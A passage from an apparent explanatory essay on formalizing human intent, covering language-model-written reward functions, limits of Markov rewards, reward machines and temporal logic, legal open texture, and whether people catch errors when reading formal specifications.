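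*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied similar preferences about how an agent works. In one simulation, an agent moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between the two foods and avoid a stool while on its way to pick up or drop an egg.

An ordinary reward function sees only the current situation and action, so it may not be able to tell what the agent delivered last or where it is going. (Some wishes have no correct reward function of this form at all.) The researchers divided the agent into a part that chooses the next subtask and a part that carries it out. Each has its own reward function, which can read the subtasks. With ordinary reward functions, the language model GPT-4o put the penalty for the stool in the wrong place:

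    Meant:    penalty for being near the stool at any point on the way
    Written:  penalty for being near the stool at the moment of picking up
              or putting down

The agent's average score for avoiding the stool was −35.2, compared with −23.4 without any rule about the stool, so trying to express the wish lowered the score. With the divided reward, the average was −3.8.

Information about the last delivery was missing, so some ordinary reward functions referred to a nonexistent variable for it, and their code wouldn't run. Others relied on the agent's location as a stand-in for the last delivery. That code ran, but the agent learned the wrong behaviour.

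In a simulated rescue mission, 69 percent of the divided rewards led the agent to follow all the preferences perfectly, compared with 12.5 percent of the ordinary ones. These percentages cover only rewards with which the agent still completed its task. Thirty people who watched videos from the rescue mission and a cooking game also preferred the agent's behavior under the divided rewards. On average, they rated the order in which it chopped vegetables 4.47 out of 5 with the divided rewards and 1.70 with the ordinary ones.

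However, the comparison somewhat favours the divided rewards. For those, the researchers gave the language model a list of subtasks and sorted the preferences into those about what to do next and those about how to do it. For the ordinary rewards, they gave it all the preferences in one description. A stakeholder who hadn't sorted their preferences might see a smaller improvement.

### Rewards written by human experts

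People made such mistakes long before language models wrote rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The perils of trial-and-error reward design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of expert error. Experts may misstate the task, or they may overfit the reward, tuning it so closely to one learning setup that it works badly in another.

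In Lee and colleagues' humanoid tasks, the hand-made rewards that came with the simulator led to success only 8 percent of the time. Their agreement with the instructions was 0.25, well below Eureka's. But the simulator had no instructions, so the researchers wrote them, and the simulator's designers could not have written rewards to match. Wang and colleagues' results were more mixed. The human designer did better in DoorKey and LavaGap but far worse in KeyCorridor.

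### Patients who are stable but not improving

A robotics researcher who sees a simulated robot throw a package can change the reward the same day, but nobody can let an agent experiment on patients to test a reward. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models write rewards for three intensive-care decisions: drugs and fluids for sepsis, ventilator settings, and dialysis doses. The agents learned from the hospital records of about 10,500 patients.

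Rewarding survival teaches an agent little about individual decisions, because the result comes only at the end, and a strong patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one may die despite good care. Designers therefore often add points for stable measurements, such as one point whenever average blood pressure is between 70 and 80. If the program checks every hour, an agent that keeps a patient at 75 for two days earns 48 points, even if the patient is no closer to going home.

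Xu and colleagues compared such rewards with the patients' records. The totals tended to match survival well but did poorly on a measure of efficient improvement. The researchers conclude that agents would learn to keep patients safe without helping them recover. Their alternative, medR, rewards changes in a health score:

    reward = discount × health after the step − health before it
             − cost of the treatment

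With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is −0.006 for a patient whose health score stays at 0.6 and 0.19 for one whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers removed the change in health from the formula for ventilation, the correlation between reward and survival fell from 0.69 to 0.41.

The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the health score replaces the underlying reward instead of adding to it, so it may change which treatment is best. The intermediate health scores also cancel, as the potentials did for the key. For a stay of a given length, recovering on the first day therefore earns no more than recovering on the last, apart from the cost of treatment. Xu and colleagues shrink the health score over time to encourage early recovery, but the reduced scores cancel too, so the reduction can favour early recovery only if recovering early shortens the stay.

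For sepsis, the agent trained with medR scored −12.4, where higher is better. An agent trained with code that GPT-5 wrote in a single attempt scored −28.7, and the doctors' decisions scored −54.5. But another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the rewards used to calculate these scores. So the medR agent's decisions fit DeepSeek-R1's formula for good treatment better than the doctors' did, which is weak evidence that patients would do better.

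### Choosing which mothers to call in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening, and health workers can phone only some of them to encourage them to continue. Software helps choose whom to call. Its standard reward function gives one point for each woman who is "engaged" in a given week, meaning she listened for more than 30 seconds. The messages last 115 seconds on average, so even this standard function can count a woman as engaged when she has missed most of a message.

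The standard reward counts every woman equally, but ARMMAN sometimes wants to prioritize a disadvantaged group, for instance when it starts work in a new region. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), Behari, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Google's language model Gemini Pro could turn such priorities into reward code. They worked with ARMMAN on 16 requests and simulated the results with data from 7,668 mothers. The language model received each group's share of the total engagement, chose the best candidate reward function and revised it.

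For a priority on older mothers, the paper prints these rewards, in which "engaged" and "oldest" are each 1 or 0:

    Researchers' version:             0.1 × engaged + 2   × engaged × oldest
    Language model, first attempt:    0.6 × engaged + 0.4 × engaged × oldest
    Language model, after revision:   1   × engaged + 0.2 × engaged × oldest

All three give priority to the oldest group, but the researchers' version makes an engaged woman in that group worth 21 times as much as any other, and the revised version only 1.2 times as much. The request doesn't specify how strong the priority should be. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) likewise uses "prioritize older individuals" as an example of an ambiguous goal.

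On a scale where choosing women at random scores 0 and the researchers' reward scores 1, the language model's rewards averaged 0.93 with revision and 0.87 without. The standard reward scored 0.57. The language model therefore usually came close to the researchers' interpretation, but a health official might mean something different.

One request was about women who are "technically challenged", which the researchers took to mean women who use a husband's or relative's phone. In one attempt, the language model also included women who can't read and those who prefer evening calls. In another, it required both a husband's phone and registration through certain organizations. Including women who can't read seems reasonable, but only someone at ARMMAN could say whether it was intended. Behari and colleagues accept that such requests may need more human input.

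#### Groups that nobody mentioned

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) examined how such rewards affect women who are not prioritized. They simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, using ARMMAN's data and invented figures for how much a call helps. When the request was to prioritize low-income women, their engagement rose, but engagement among highly educated women fell.

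This can happen whenever two characteristics are related and the number of calls is fixed. Suppose there are 1,000 women and 100 calls:

| | Highly educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 50 | 450 |
| Higher income | 300 | 200 |

Highly educated women get 35 calls if everyone has the same chance, but only 10 if all the calls go to women with low incomes, even though nobody mentioned education.

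A request with two priorities can also be ambiguous. "Prioritize low-income and older mothers" could become either of these:

    engaged × low income × older
    engaged × low income + engaged × older

The first reward function gives no points for a young woman with a low income. The second gives one point for her and two for a woman who belongs to both groups. Verma and colleagues found that Behari and colleagues' method sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward that harmed one group when another reward would have been better for both.

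Verma and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by adding a sentence to the request, asking the language model not to change how engagement was distributed across characteristics that the request didn't otherwise mention. The shift in those characteristics fell only from 0.302 to 0.276 on their measure, while the priority groups went from a gain of 6.8 percent to a loss of 0.3 percent.

The alternative method takes the final choice away from the language model. The model writes 20 candidate rewards, and an ordinary program simulates each one and scores it separately on every part of the request. The user chooses how to combine the scores, for example by taking the highest total or by maximizing the lowest score. With the extra sentence, this method reduced the shift from 0.316 to 0.099 and increased the priority groups' gain from 13.1 to 15.4 percent.

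Someone still has to decide whether a shift is unwanted. If low-income mothers had been getting too few calls, moving calls away from highly educated women might be what the health officials intended, and a rule that preserved the old distribution would prevent it.

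## Kinds of intent that resist formalization

Health officials in India who asked for priority for low-income mothers may never have considered whether they wanted fewer calls to go to highly educated women. If so, even a skilled writer of reward functions could not have captured their preference, because they had not formed one yet. Robodebt was a different kind of failure, because the law already stated how to count a person's income.

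| Situation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The intent is settled and easy to state, but the code differs from it | Robodebt averaged a year's earnings instead of using each fortnight's | Correct the formula |
| The intent is settled, but the formal language in use can't express it | A robot should keep to the same side in every corridor, whichever side that is | Use a richer language |
| The intent isn't settled | A park bans vehicles, and someone wants to put an old truck there as a memorial | Someone has to decide |

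To tell these apart, a modeller can ask the stakeholder what should happen in a series of cases, including odd ones. If the stakeholder doesn't know, the intent isn't settled. Otherwise, the modeller can look for a formula that gives the same answers. For Gothenburg's walking distances and Medicaid's rule about individuals, that formula fits on one line. Both requests were easy to formalize, although repairing the damage took months or years.

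### A wish that no ordinary reward expresses

Suppose a hospital robot goes back and forth between an east and a west corridor. In each it can keep left or keep right. The staff don't mind which, but they want to know where to walk, so the robot should choose the same side in both. A learning agent's policy is the rule that tells it what to do in each situation, or state. This robot has four possible policies:

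| Policy | East corridor | West corridor | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Left | Left | Yes |
| Always right | Right | Right | Yes |
| Mixed 1 | Left | Right | No |
| Mixed 2 | Right | Left | No |

The designer wants a reward function that makes the two acceptable policies optimal and the mixed ones worse. In the standard form of reward, which researchers call Markov, each reward depends only on the current state and action, here the corridor and the side. No such reward works:

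1. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, so that no other policy earns a higher total from either corridor.
2. Because "always left" is optimal, left is a best choice in the east corridor and in the west corridor.
3. Because "always right" is optimal, right is also a best choice in each of them.
4. The robot therefore loses nothing by going left in one corridor and right in the other, so both mixed policies are optimal too.

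Perhaps the designer would settle for less, and let the two acceptable policies earn different amounts as long as each earns more than either mixed one. Let E-left be everything the robot earns in the east corridor by keeping left there, and so on for the others. The robot visits both corridors in turn whichever side it takes, so the totals simply add up:

    Always left + always right  =  (E-left + W-left)  + (E-right + W-right)
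    Mixed 1 + mixed 2           =  (E-left + W-right) + (E-right + W-left)

The right-hand sides contain the same four amounts, so the acceptable policies together earn exactly as much as the mixed ones together. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the mixed ones.

This is a variation on a result by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their two-state example, the agent has to take different actions in the two states, and policies are compared by the reward they earn from a fixed starting point. Another example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without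 one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's wishes aren't random, so these shares don't show how often a real request would fail. More usefully, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It requires a list of the acceptable policies and an exact description of the world.

The staff want the robot to keep to the same side in both corridors, but a designer in a hurry might just tell it to keep left. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward function can make any single fixed policy optimal, and here one point for each corridor on the left would be enough. If a broken bed then blocks the left side of the west corridor, the robot will keep right there and left in the east corridor. To follow the staff's request, it would have to keep right in both.

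### Risk, competing goals and the way back

Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for three families of tasks and find that ordinary rewards can express almost none of the tasks in any family.

Tasks with several objectives can resist formalization, because a single reward can represent them only if the stakeholder's way of combining the objectives amounts to a weighted sum. For example, a stakeholder may want a robot to deliver to two wards so that neither does badly, which is not a weighted sum. The robot should next serve the ward that has had fewer deliveries so far, but a reward based only on its current position and action doesn't reflect past deliveries.

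"Safety above all" fails for another reason. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and injuring someone loses 1,000,000. The robot will accept a one in two million risk of injury to make one extra delivery, because the expected loss is only half a point. A bigger penalty reduces the risk the robot accepts, but never to zero. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that a strict priority like this needs two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, with the second counting only when the first is tied. But a strict priority would keep the robot in its charging bay if moving carried any risk, so a single number with a very large penalty may be closer to what the hospital means.

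The next family concerns risk. Skalse and Abate note that someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a game that shows why this is hard to write as a reward for each step. A coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1, and then the agent may take another 0 or 1:

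| Policy | Possible totals | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Take the opposite of the toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the penalty for each unit of variance is more than 2 points, the steady policy is better. But that policy requires one choice after heads and another after tails, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't favour the right one each time unless the state includes the result of the toss.

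Skalse and Abate call the third family modal tasks, because they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a hospital with one-way fire doors, a designer could list every place from which the robot can't get back and penalize each one. Some reward can express the instruction for any particular building, but no single reward can express it for all buildings. So when the caretaker changes a lock, the list is out of date, and the robot may strand itself without a penalty.

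### Richer languages

The designer can easily solve the corridor problem by adding the side the robot last took to the description of its state and giving a reward of 1 for taking the same side again. Recording the coin toss in the state solves the risk example in the same way. Qian and colleagues' kitchen agent, which was supposed to alternate between apples and eggs, needed the same kind of memory.

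Bowling and colleagues explain when memory is needed. They list five conditions on a person's preferences and prove that an ordinary reward can express the preferences exactly when all five hold, provided the discount may vary from step to step. Four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

- The person can compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equally good.
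- Preferences don't run in circles.
- If A is better than B, a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery between B and C.
- For any outcome between a good one and a bad one, some gamble on the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive.

"Safety above all" breaks the last of these. Under the fifth condition, which is new, what has just happened can reduce how much the person cares about the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse which of them is better. The hospital staff's wish is not irrational, but it breaks this condition because going left in the west corridor is better after going left in the east corridor and worse after going right there. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating rewards as a language whose expressions refer to preferences, so that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. In these terms, the language's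 vocabulary is too small to express what the staff want.

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe, build the memory into the reward. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and events move it from one to another. The corridor machine needs three:

Start:       robot keeps left  → go to "Left"
                 robot keeps right → go to "Right"
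    In "Left":   robot keeps left  → 1 point, stay
                 robot keeps right → 0 points, go to "Right"
    In "Right":  robot keeps right → 1 point, stay
                 robot keeps left  → 0 points, go to "Left"

*RM-VLM* (2026) presents a system that generates reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, so users needn't write them by hand. The main limitation of reward machines is their fixed number of internal states, so a machine that checks whether a robot brought back as many trolleys as it took out can only count up to some maximum. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, offer an extension with enough memory to count past a fixed maximum.

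Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about whole sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It expresses the corridor wish in a line:

    always (left)  OR  always (right)

The formula is either true or false of a whole run, so a robot that changes sides once in ten years gets the same score as one that changes sides every day. "Always" is also hard to learn, because a robot that has kept left for a year might still switch tomorrow. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learning algorithm can guarantee good results after a finite number of trials only if a limited number of steps is enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Keep to one side for the next 1,000 corridors" would meet that condition.

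*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current methods. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express objectives that the other can't. A designer therefore has to know roughly what kind of request a stakeholder is making before choosing how to formalize it, but most software for learning from people's feedback assumes an ordinary reward, which fixes that choice in advance.

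### Wishes that nobody has settled

A more expressive formal language doesn't help when a stakeholder's wishes are unsettled. The program will still return an answer for the memorial truck as quickly as for a bus, but the answer won't reflect a decision anyone made. Wishes can be unsettled for several reasons, and a hard case for each shows how much a formula can capture.

#### Open texture

The ban on vehicles in a park comes from a 1958 debate between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart used it to argue that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, such as roller skates.

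Hart later called this the open texture of law, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Laws have to refer to classes of things, and people have to recognize particular things as members of a class. One of his examples is a child's electric toy car in a park where vehicles are banned. Whoever wrote the ban wanted a peaceful park and was thinking of real traffic. They hadn't considered how much peace to give up for the pleasure of children with toy cars, so if a programmer asked what they had intended, they would have to decide on the spot.

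In Fuller's harder counterexample, some people want to set up a truck in perfect working order in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle in everyday speech, so the doubt doesn't come from the word. Schauer explains that for Fuller, nobody could tell whether the rule covered this truck without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, doubt can arise in the core as well as at the edges.

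A programmer could add an exception:

    vehicle AND NOT memorial → forbidden

The next year the veterans want to drive the memorial around the park on the anniversary of a battle, and the exception allows it. Each amendment settles only the case that prompted it. A strict definition, such as "anything with a motor that weighs over 50 kilograms", would end the discussion, but it would also ban most powered wheelchairs, even though nobody had decided to ban them.

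Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who thought that language itself is necessarily open-textured. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against confusing Hart's idea with Waismann's. The difference matters to a modeller because careful drafting can reduce doubts about words, but it can't make a choice between peace and play that the council hasn't made.

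#### Discretion granted on purpose

Discretion is the power to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. Lawmakers often grant it because they know they can't foresee every case, so this gap in the rules is deliberate, unlike the one in the toy car example.

Suppose a university's regulations state that an examiner "may" accept work up to a day late. A student hands in an essay nine hours late because she spent the night in hospital with an injured flatmate. A program that always accepts such work moves the deadline by a day, while one that never accepts it removes the examiner's discretion, as the Australian payment system did after "must" became "may". A list of acceptable reasons fails when someone has a good reason that isn't on it. This university's list might include sick relatives but not flatmates.

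The university could even have the program accept 60 percent of late essays at random, to match the rate at which examiners accepted them in the past. But the regulation requires someone to consider why each student was late, and nobody would have done so. A program can still help by blocking any penalty until an examiner has entered a decision with a reason, which formalizes who must decide but not what they decide.

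Early projects to turn legislation into code mostly avoided discretionary provisions, according to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*. Their own project could not avoid them, because it coded an Australian law on financial products that mixes fixed rules with discretionary ones. Under one provision, for example, the regulator can intervene when a product risks significant detriment to consumers.

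Discretion has its own dangers. Officials can be prejudiced or give in to pressure, as Gothenburg's school authority feared.

#### Values with no common scale

A hospital receives a donation that would pay for either a quiet room for bereaved families or a part-time research nurse. After a long discussion, the committee finds the two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, adding £100 to the budget for the room should make the room the better choice, and the committee members would reject that suggestion.

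A single score can't represent this, because of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function has ruled out incomparable values from the start. Using several scoring functions, and counting one option as better only if they all agree, avoids the problem:

| Option | Score if comfort matters most | Score if research matters most |
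|---|---|---|
| Family room | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Family room with £100 more | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Research nurse | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The extra £100 improves the room on both scores, but the room still doesn't beat the nurse on both. This captures the committee's view accurately, but it also means the program outputs "no preference" for the donation, so somebody still has to choose.

Forcing people to state a preference can make their choices less consistent. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who were allowed to put off a choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose. A model that allowed for gaps in their preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard theory did. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the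 data used to align AI systems with human values generally come from people who must pick one of two answers. Some feedback that looks careless may therefore come from people who had no preference to report.

#### Stakeholders who disagree

Sometimes every person knows what they want and the group still doesn't. Three nurses rank three rosters, and the manager asks for the one that most of them prefer:

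| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cy | C | A | B |

A group's majority preferences can run in a circle. If Ann and Cy prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cy prefer C to A, then a score that matched the majority's preferences would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. A better formal language wouldn't resolve it, because the votes don't determine a winner.

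Ranking rosters by a weighted sum of each nurse's satisfaction never produces a cycle. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weighted sum is the only option under fairly mild conditions, which Skalse and Abate summarize in extending his theorem to learning agents. The group's preferences, like each member's, must follow from the average value of some score, and the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Once a modeller has to choose them, the disagreement about rosters becomes one about whose wishes count for more, as it did with Boston's school start times, and the modeller has no special authority to settle it.

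#### Wishes formed on seeing the result

Suppose a manager looks at a roster in which each nurse works two whole weekends a month, and asks for the weekend work to be spread out. The next roster gives every nurse one day off each weekend. She now thinks a full weekend off is worth more than an even spread, and asks for the first roster back.

The manager may have discovered what she wanted all along, or she may have decided only when she saw the rosters. To find out, one could show other managers the same two rosters, with half seeing them in the opposite order. If they all end up with the same request, the preference probably existed before the questions, but if their requests depend on the order, there was no fixed preference to uncover.

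Constraint acquisition and other methods that learn from people's reactions usually rely on what those people want staying the same. When a manager is still making up her mind, it is better to treat a formalization as a draft and set a date to review it.

### Can law be coded?

Law contains both settled and unsettled intent, and scholars disagree about how much there is of each. Solum, in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, calls the law determinate in a given case if only one result is compatible with the legal materials, indeterminate if any result is, and underdeterminate if the law rules out some results but leaves more than one. The income of a Robodebt claimant who earned nothing in a fortnight is determinate, because it can only be zero. The case of the late essay is underdeterminate, because the examiner may accept or penalize the essay but may not expel the student.

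*The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden, 2011) argues that the law is more determinate in some contexts than in others. This supports the moderate position that programmers can code the determinate parts of the law and should leave the rest to people.

Others expect far more from computers. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that computation will make the law clearer even where many factors influence a decision. The strongest version of this view is the "legal singularity", a future in which computers can settle any legal question in advance. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, are among its critics. The toy car example is a good reason to agree with them. A computer might predict very accurately what a court would decide about the car, but the prediction wouldn't explain why the council preferred peace to play, and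 if courts began to follow such predictions, nobody would weigh peace against play.

At the other extreme, Pi's *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* argues that neither statutes nor precedents can determine the outcome of any dispute, so any regularity in legal decisions must have causes outside the law, such as social conditioning. Solum answers sweeping claims like this by arguing that easy cases exist. Even if Pi is right about the causes, a programmer needs only the regularity, for example that no tribunal would have found that a claimant without a job earned $1,000 a fortnight.

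In 1986 a team that coded the British Nationality Act reported "little difficulty" in resolving its ambiguities. Later researchers were less confident. Burdon and colleagues cite a finding of 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision. Such numbers grow quickly because the readings of each ambiguous connecting word multiply. Four words with two readings each and one with three give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48. But a lawyer can choose one of the 48 before anyone writes code, so this kind of ambiguity makes coding harder but not impossible.

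Diver objects in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that code takes effect before anyone has interpreted it. People have to interpret a legal text to apply it, which gives everyone affected a chance to argue about its meaning. Diver still sees a use for software that helps people draft or search legislation, but the danger grows as code moves from assisting the readers of a text to replacing the text.

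On balance, the moderate position holds up, with two qualifications. Determinate law can be coded, but not easily, as the bankruptcy experiment showed. Whether a rule is determinate also depends more on the case than on the rule itself. The ban on vehicles clearly covers a bus, but whether it covers the memorial is unsettled. An agency that sorts its rules into "can be coded" and "needs judgement" will therefore still find hard cases among the rules it marked as codable.

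### Leaving the standard in words

An organization can also leave a standard as it is and have someone apply it to each case, as judges do with "undue hardship". A language model can now do this too, if it is given the standard's wording and the facts of the case.

If a reader, rather than a coded measure, judges whether a request was met, nobody has to foresee exceptions such as a flatmate being in hospital. A reader can also notice things that the measure leaves out. In one case, a language model saw on video that a robot was pushing its package with its torso.

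Consistency is a weak point. Suppose that a decision-maker, human or machine, reaches the usual answer in a certain type of case 90 percent of the time:

    Chance that two decisions on the same case differ:
    2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

    With a majority of three independent decisions each time:
    usual answer = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%
    chance of a difference = 2 × 0.972 × 0.028 ≈ 5%

Language models vary in how they interpret loose instructions. Gemini Pro's changing readings of "technically challenged" are better evidence of this than the wide spread among Claude Haiku 4.5's reward functions in Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, because faulty code caused much of that spread. People vary too, as the three coders of Australia's Copyright Act did.

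An agency could make a language model give the same answer to the same input every time by fixing its settings and never updating it. The model would still make mistakes, and a small change in how an applicant describes the same facts could still change its answer. The evidence on forced choices suggests that a simpler improvement is to let the person or the model mark a case as too close to call and pass it on.

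A vague standard makes decisions harder to predict, even if the decisions are good. A nurse who knows that the limit is two weekends a month can plan a holiday, but one who is promised a "reasonable" number has to wait for the roster. This uncertainty mostly harms people with little money or time, because they are the least able to risk applying and being refused.

The effect on appeals is mixed. An examiner who rejects an essay can explain why, and an appeal panel can ask whether she considered the hospital visit. A language model can also write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what led to the answer, so a panel that finds it convincing could be approving a decision made on other grounds. Code is easier to examine in principle, since anyone can run it again with different facts, but the court in Gothenburg never asked to see it.

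Even a rule written entirely in code needs a description in words of what it is meant to do. Grimmelmann (2023), in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, imagines a cash machine that pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons. If the program were the only statement of the rule, its bugs would be part of the rule, and the money would belong to whoever found the buttons. People can call the payout a bug only because they can compare the program with a standard outside it.

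An agency can combine the two approaches by coding the clear cases and sending the rest to a person:

    bus             → forbidden
    pram            → allowed
    anything else   → ask the park keeper

This gives most visitors a predictable answer and leaves the toy car to a person's judgment. But the program has to recognize which cases are unclear, and Fuller's truck looks like a clear one. A program that can identify trucks will classify it with the buses and never refer it to the keeper. The veterans would need their own way to reach the keeper before anyone tows the memorial.

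## Whether people notice a wrong formalization when they read it

A programmer who codes the ban on vehicles in the park will probably show the rule to the council and ask for approval. Reading is the most common check on a formalization because it needs no special tools and leaves a signed record. A council member can easily follow three lines about buses and prams, but a formula that controls a robot is harder to read. A reader's signature is weak evidence that a formula is correct unless the reader would have refused to sign a wrong one.

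### Readers who approve too much

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people's reading of signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how something such as a robot's position may change over time. In this language, G[0,30] means "at every step from 0 to 30" and F[0,30] means "at one or more steps from 0 to 30". Suppose a robot starts at home and has to fetch a flag and bring it back without going near a guard:

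    F[0,15](at the flag)  AND  F[0,30](at home)  AND  G[0,30](away from the guard)

This looks right, but the robot is already at home at step 0. It therefore meets the second condition before it moves, and it can walk to the flag and stay there. A correct version starts counting the return journey when the robot reaches the flag:

    F[0,15](at the flag AND F[0,15](at home))  AND  G[0,30](away from the guard)

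The 62 participants judged rules for a similar game on a grid. Most were volunteers from the general public, and some worked in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each saw 30 rules and decided whether each rule was valid (every plan that followed it would win), whether no plan could follow it, or whether a plan could follow it and still lose.

Participants averaged 45 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent, but approving every rule without reading it would have given about 50 percent, because half the rules were valid.

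Participants approved rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In the example above, a reader who pictures the robot fetching the flag and carrying it home will see that this plan obeys the formula, and may never think of a robot that stays at the flag.

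Participants read some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, in random order. They preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. An English version of the faulty rule would still require the robot to be at home at some step from 0 to 30, which readers could mistake for a requirement to return home.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong, so asking them whether they were sure would not have separated their correct approvals from their mistaken ones. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

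### Making readers show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to make people read more actively. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a rule before approving it, or one losing path that obeyed it before rejecting it. In one of these groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule. A third group only read. Everyone judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would average 50 percent accuracy.

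| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. The improvement on the earlier 45 percent means little, because there were only two possible answers this time. The readers showed no significant bias towards approval.

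Drawing three winning paths shows that a rule allows the robot to win, but a valid rule must also prevent it from losing. People who wrongly approved an invalid rule had usually drawn paths that obeyed it, so they understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed the way to lose. One participant described the more promising method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught.

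### Formulas that seem to say something else

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors. They studied linear temporal logic, the language used to express the corridor robot's "always left or always right". They began the project after two of them heard a robotics talk that introduced the logic with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

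They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used the language before. The formulas described a panel of coloured lights. Two of the common misreadings were:

| Formula | How people misread it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Red → next next next Red | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | If red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth |
| Red until Green | Red stays on until green comes on, or forever if green never does | Red stays on until green comes on, and green must come on eventually |

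In the first misreading, the reader adds an "always" that isn't there. In the second, the reader misses that "until" requires the later event to happen. About half of the 57 students in one round made the second mistake, as did a few researchers. It could matter in a hospital, where a pump that stays off all day because the doctor rejects the dose violates the rule "pump off until dose confirmed".

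The researchers misread 15 percent of the formulas they had to put into English, and the two main groups of students misread 23 and 24 percent. These were single, short formulas. If a reader had a 15 percent chance of misreading each formula in a document, independently of the others, the chance of reading ten correctly would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. (One person's mistakes probably repeat, so this is only a rough guide.)

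Writing was harder still, with error rates of 28 percent for the researchers and 47 percent for both groups of students. Asked to express that the red light is on at exactly one step, several people, including researchers, wrote:

    eventually (Red AND next always not Red)

This formula requires only that red eventually goes off for good, so red may go on and off any number of times before that. The writers seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time red comes on. If they checked their formula, they would probably make the same assumption and approve it.

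### Translating the formula back

A reader who doesn't know the logic can ask a language model to translate the formula back into plain language, and then compare the result with the original request. This works if the translation is accurate. Suppose that each step is one minute:

Request:          Whenever a patient presses the button, a nurse gets an
                      alert in the next minute.
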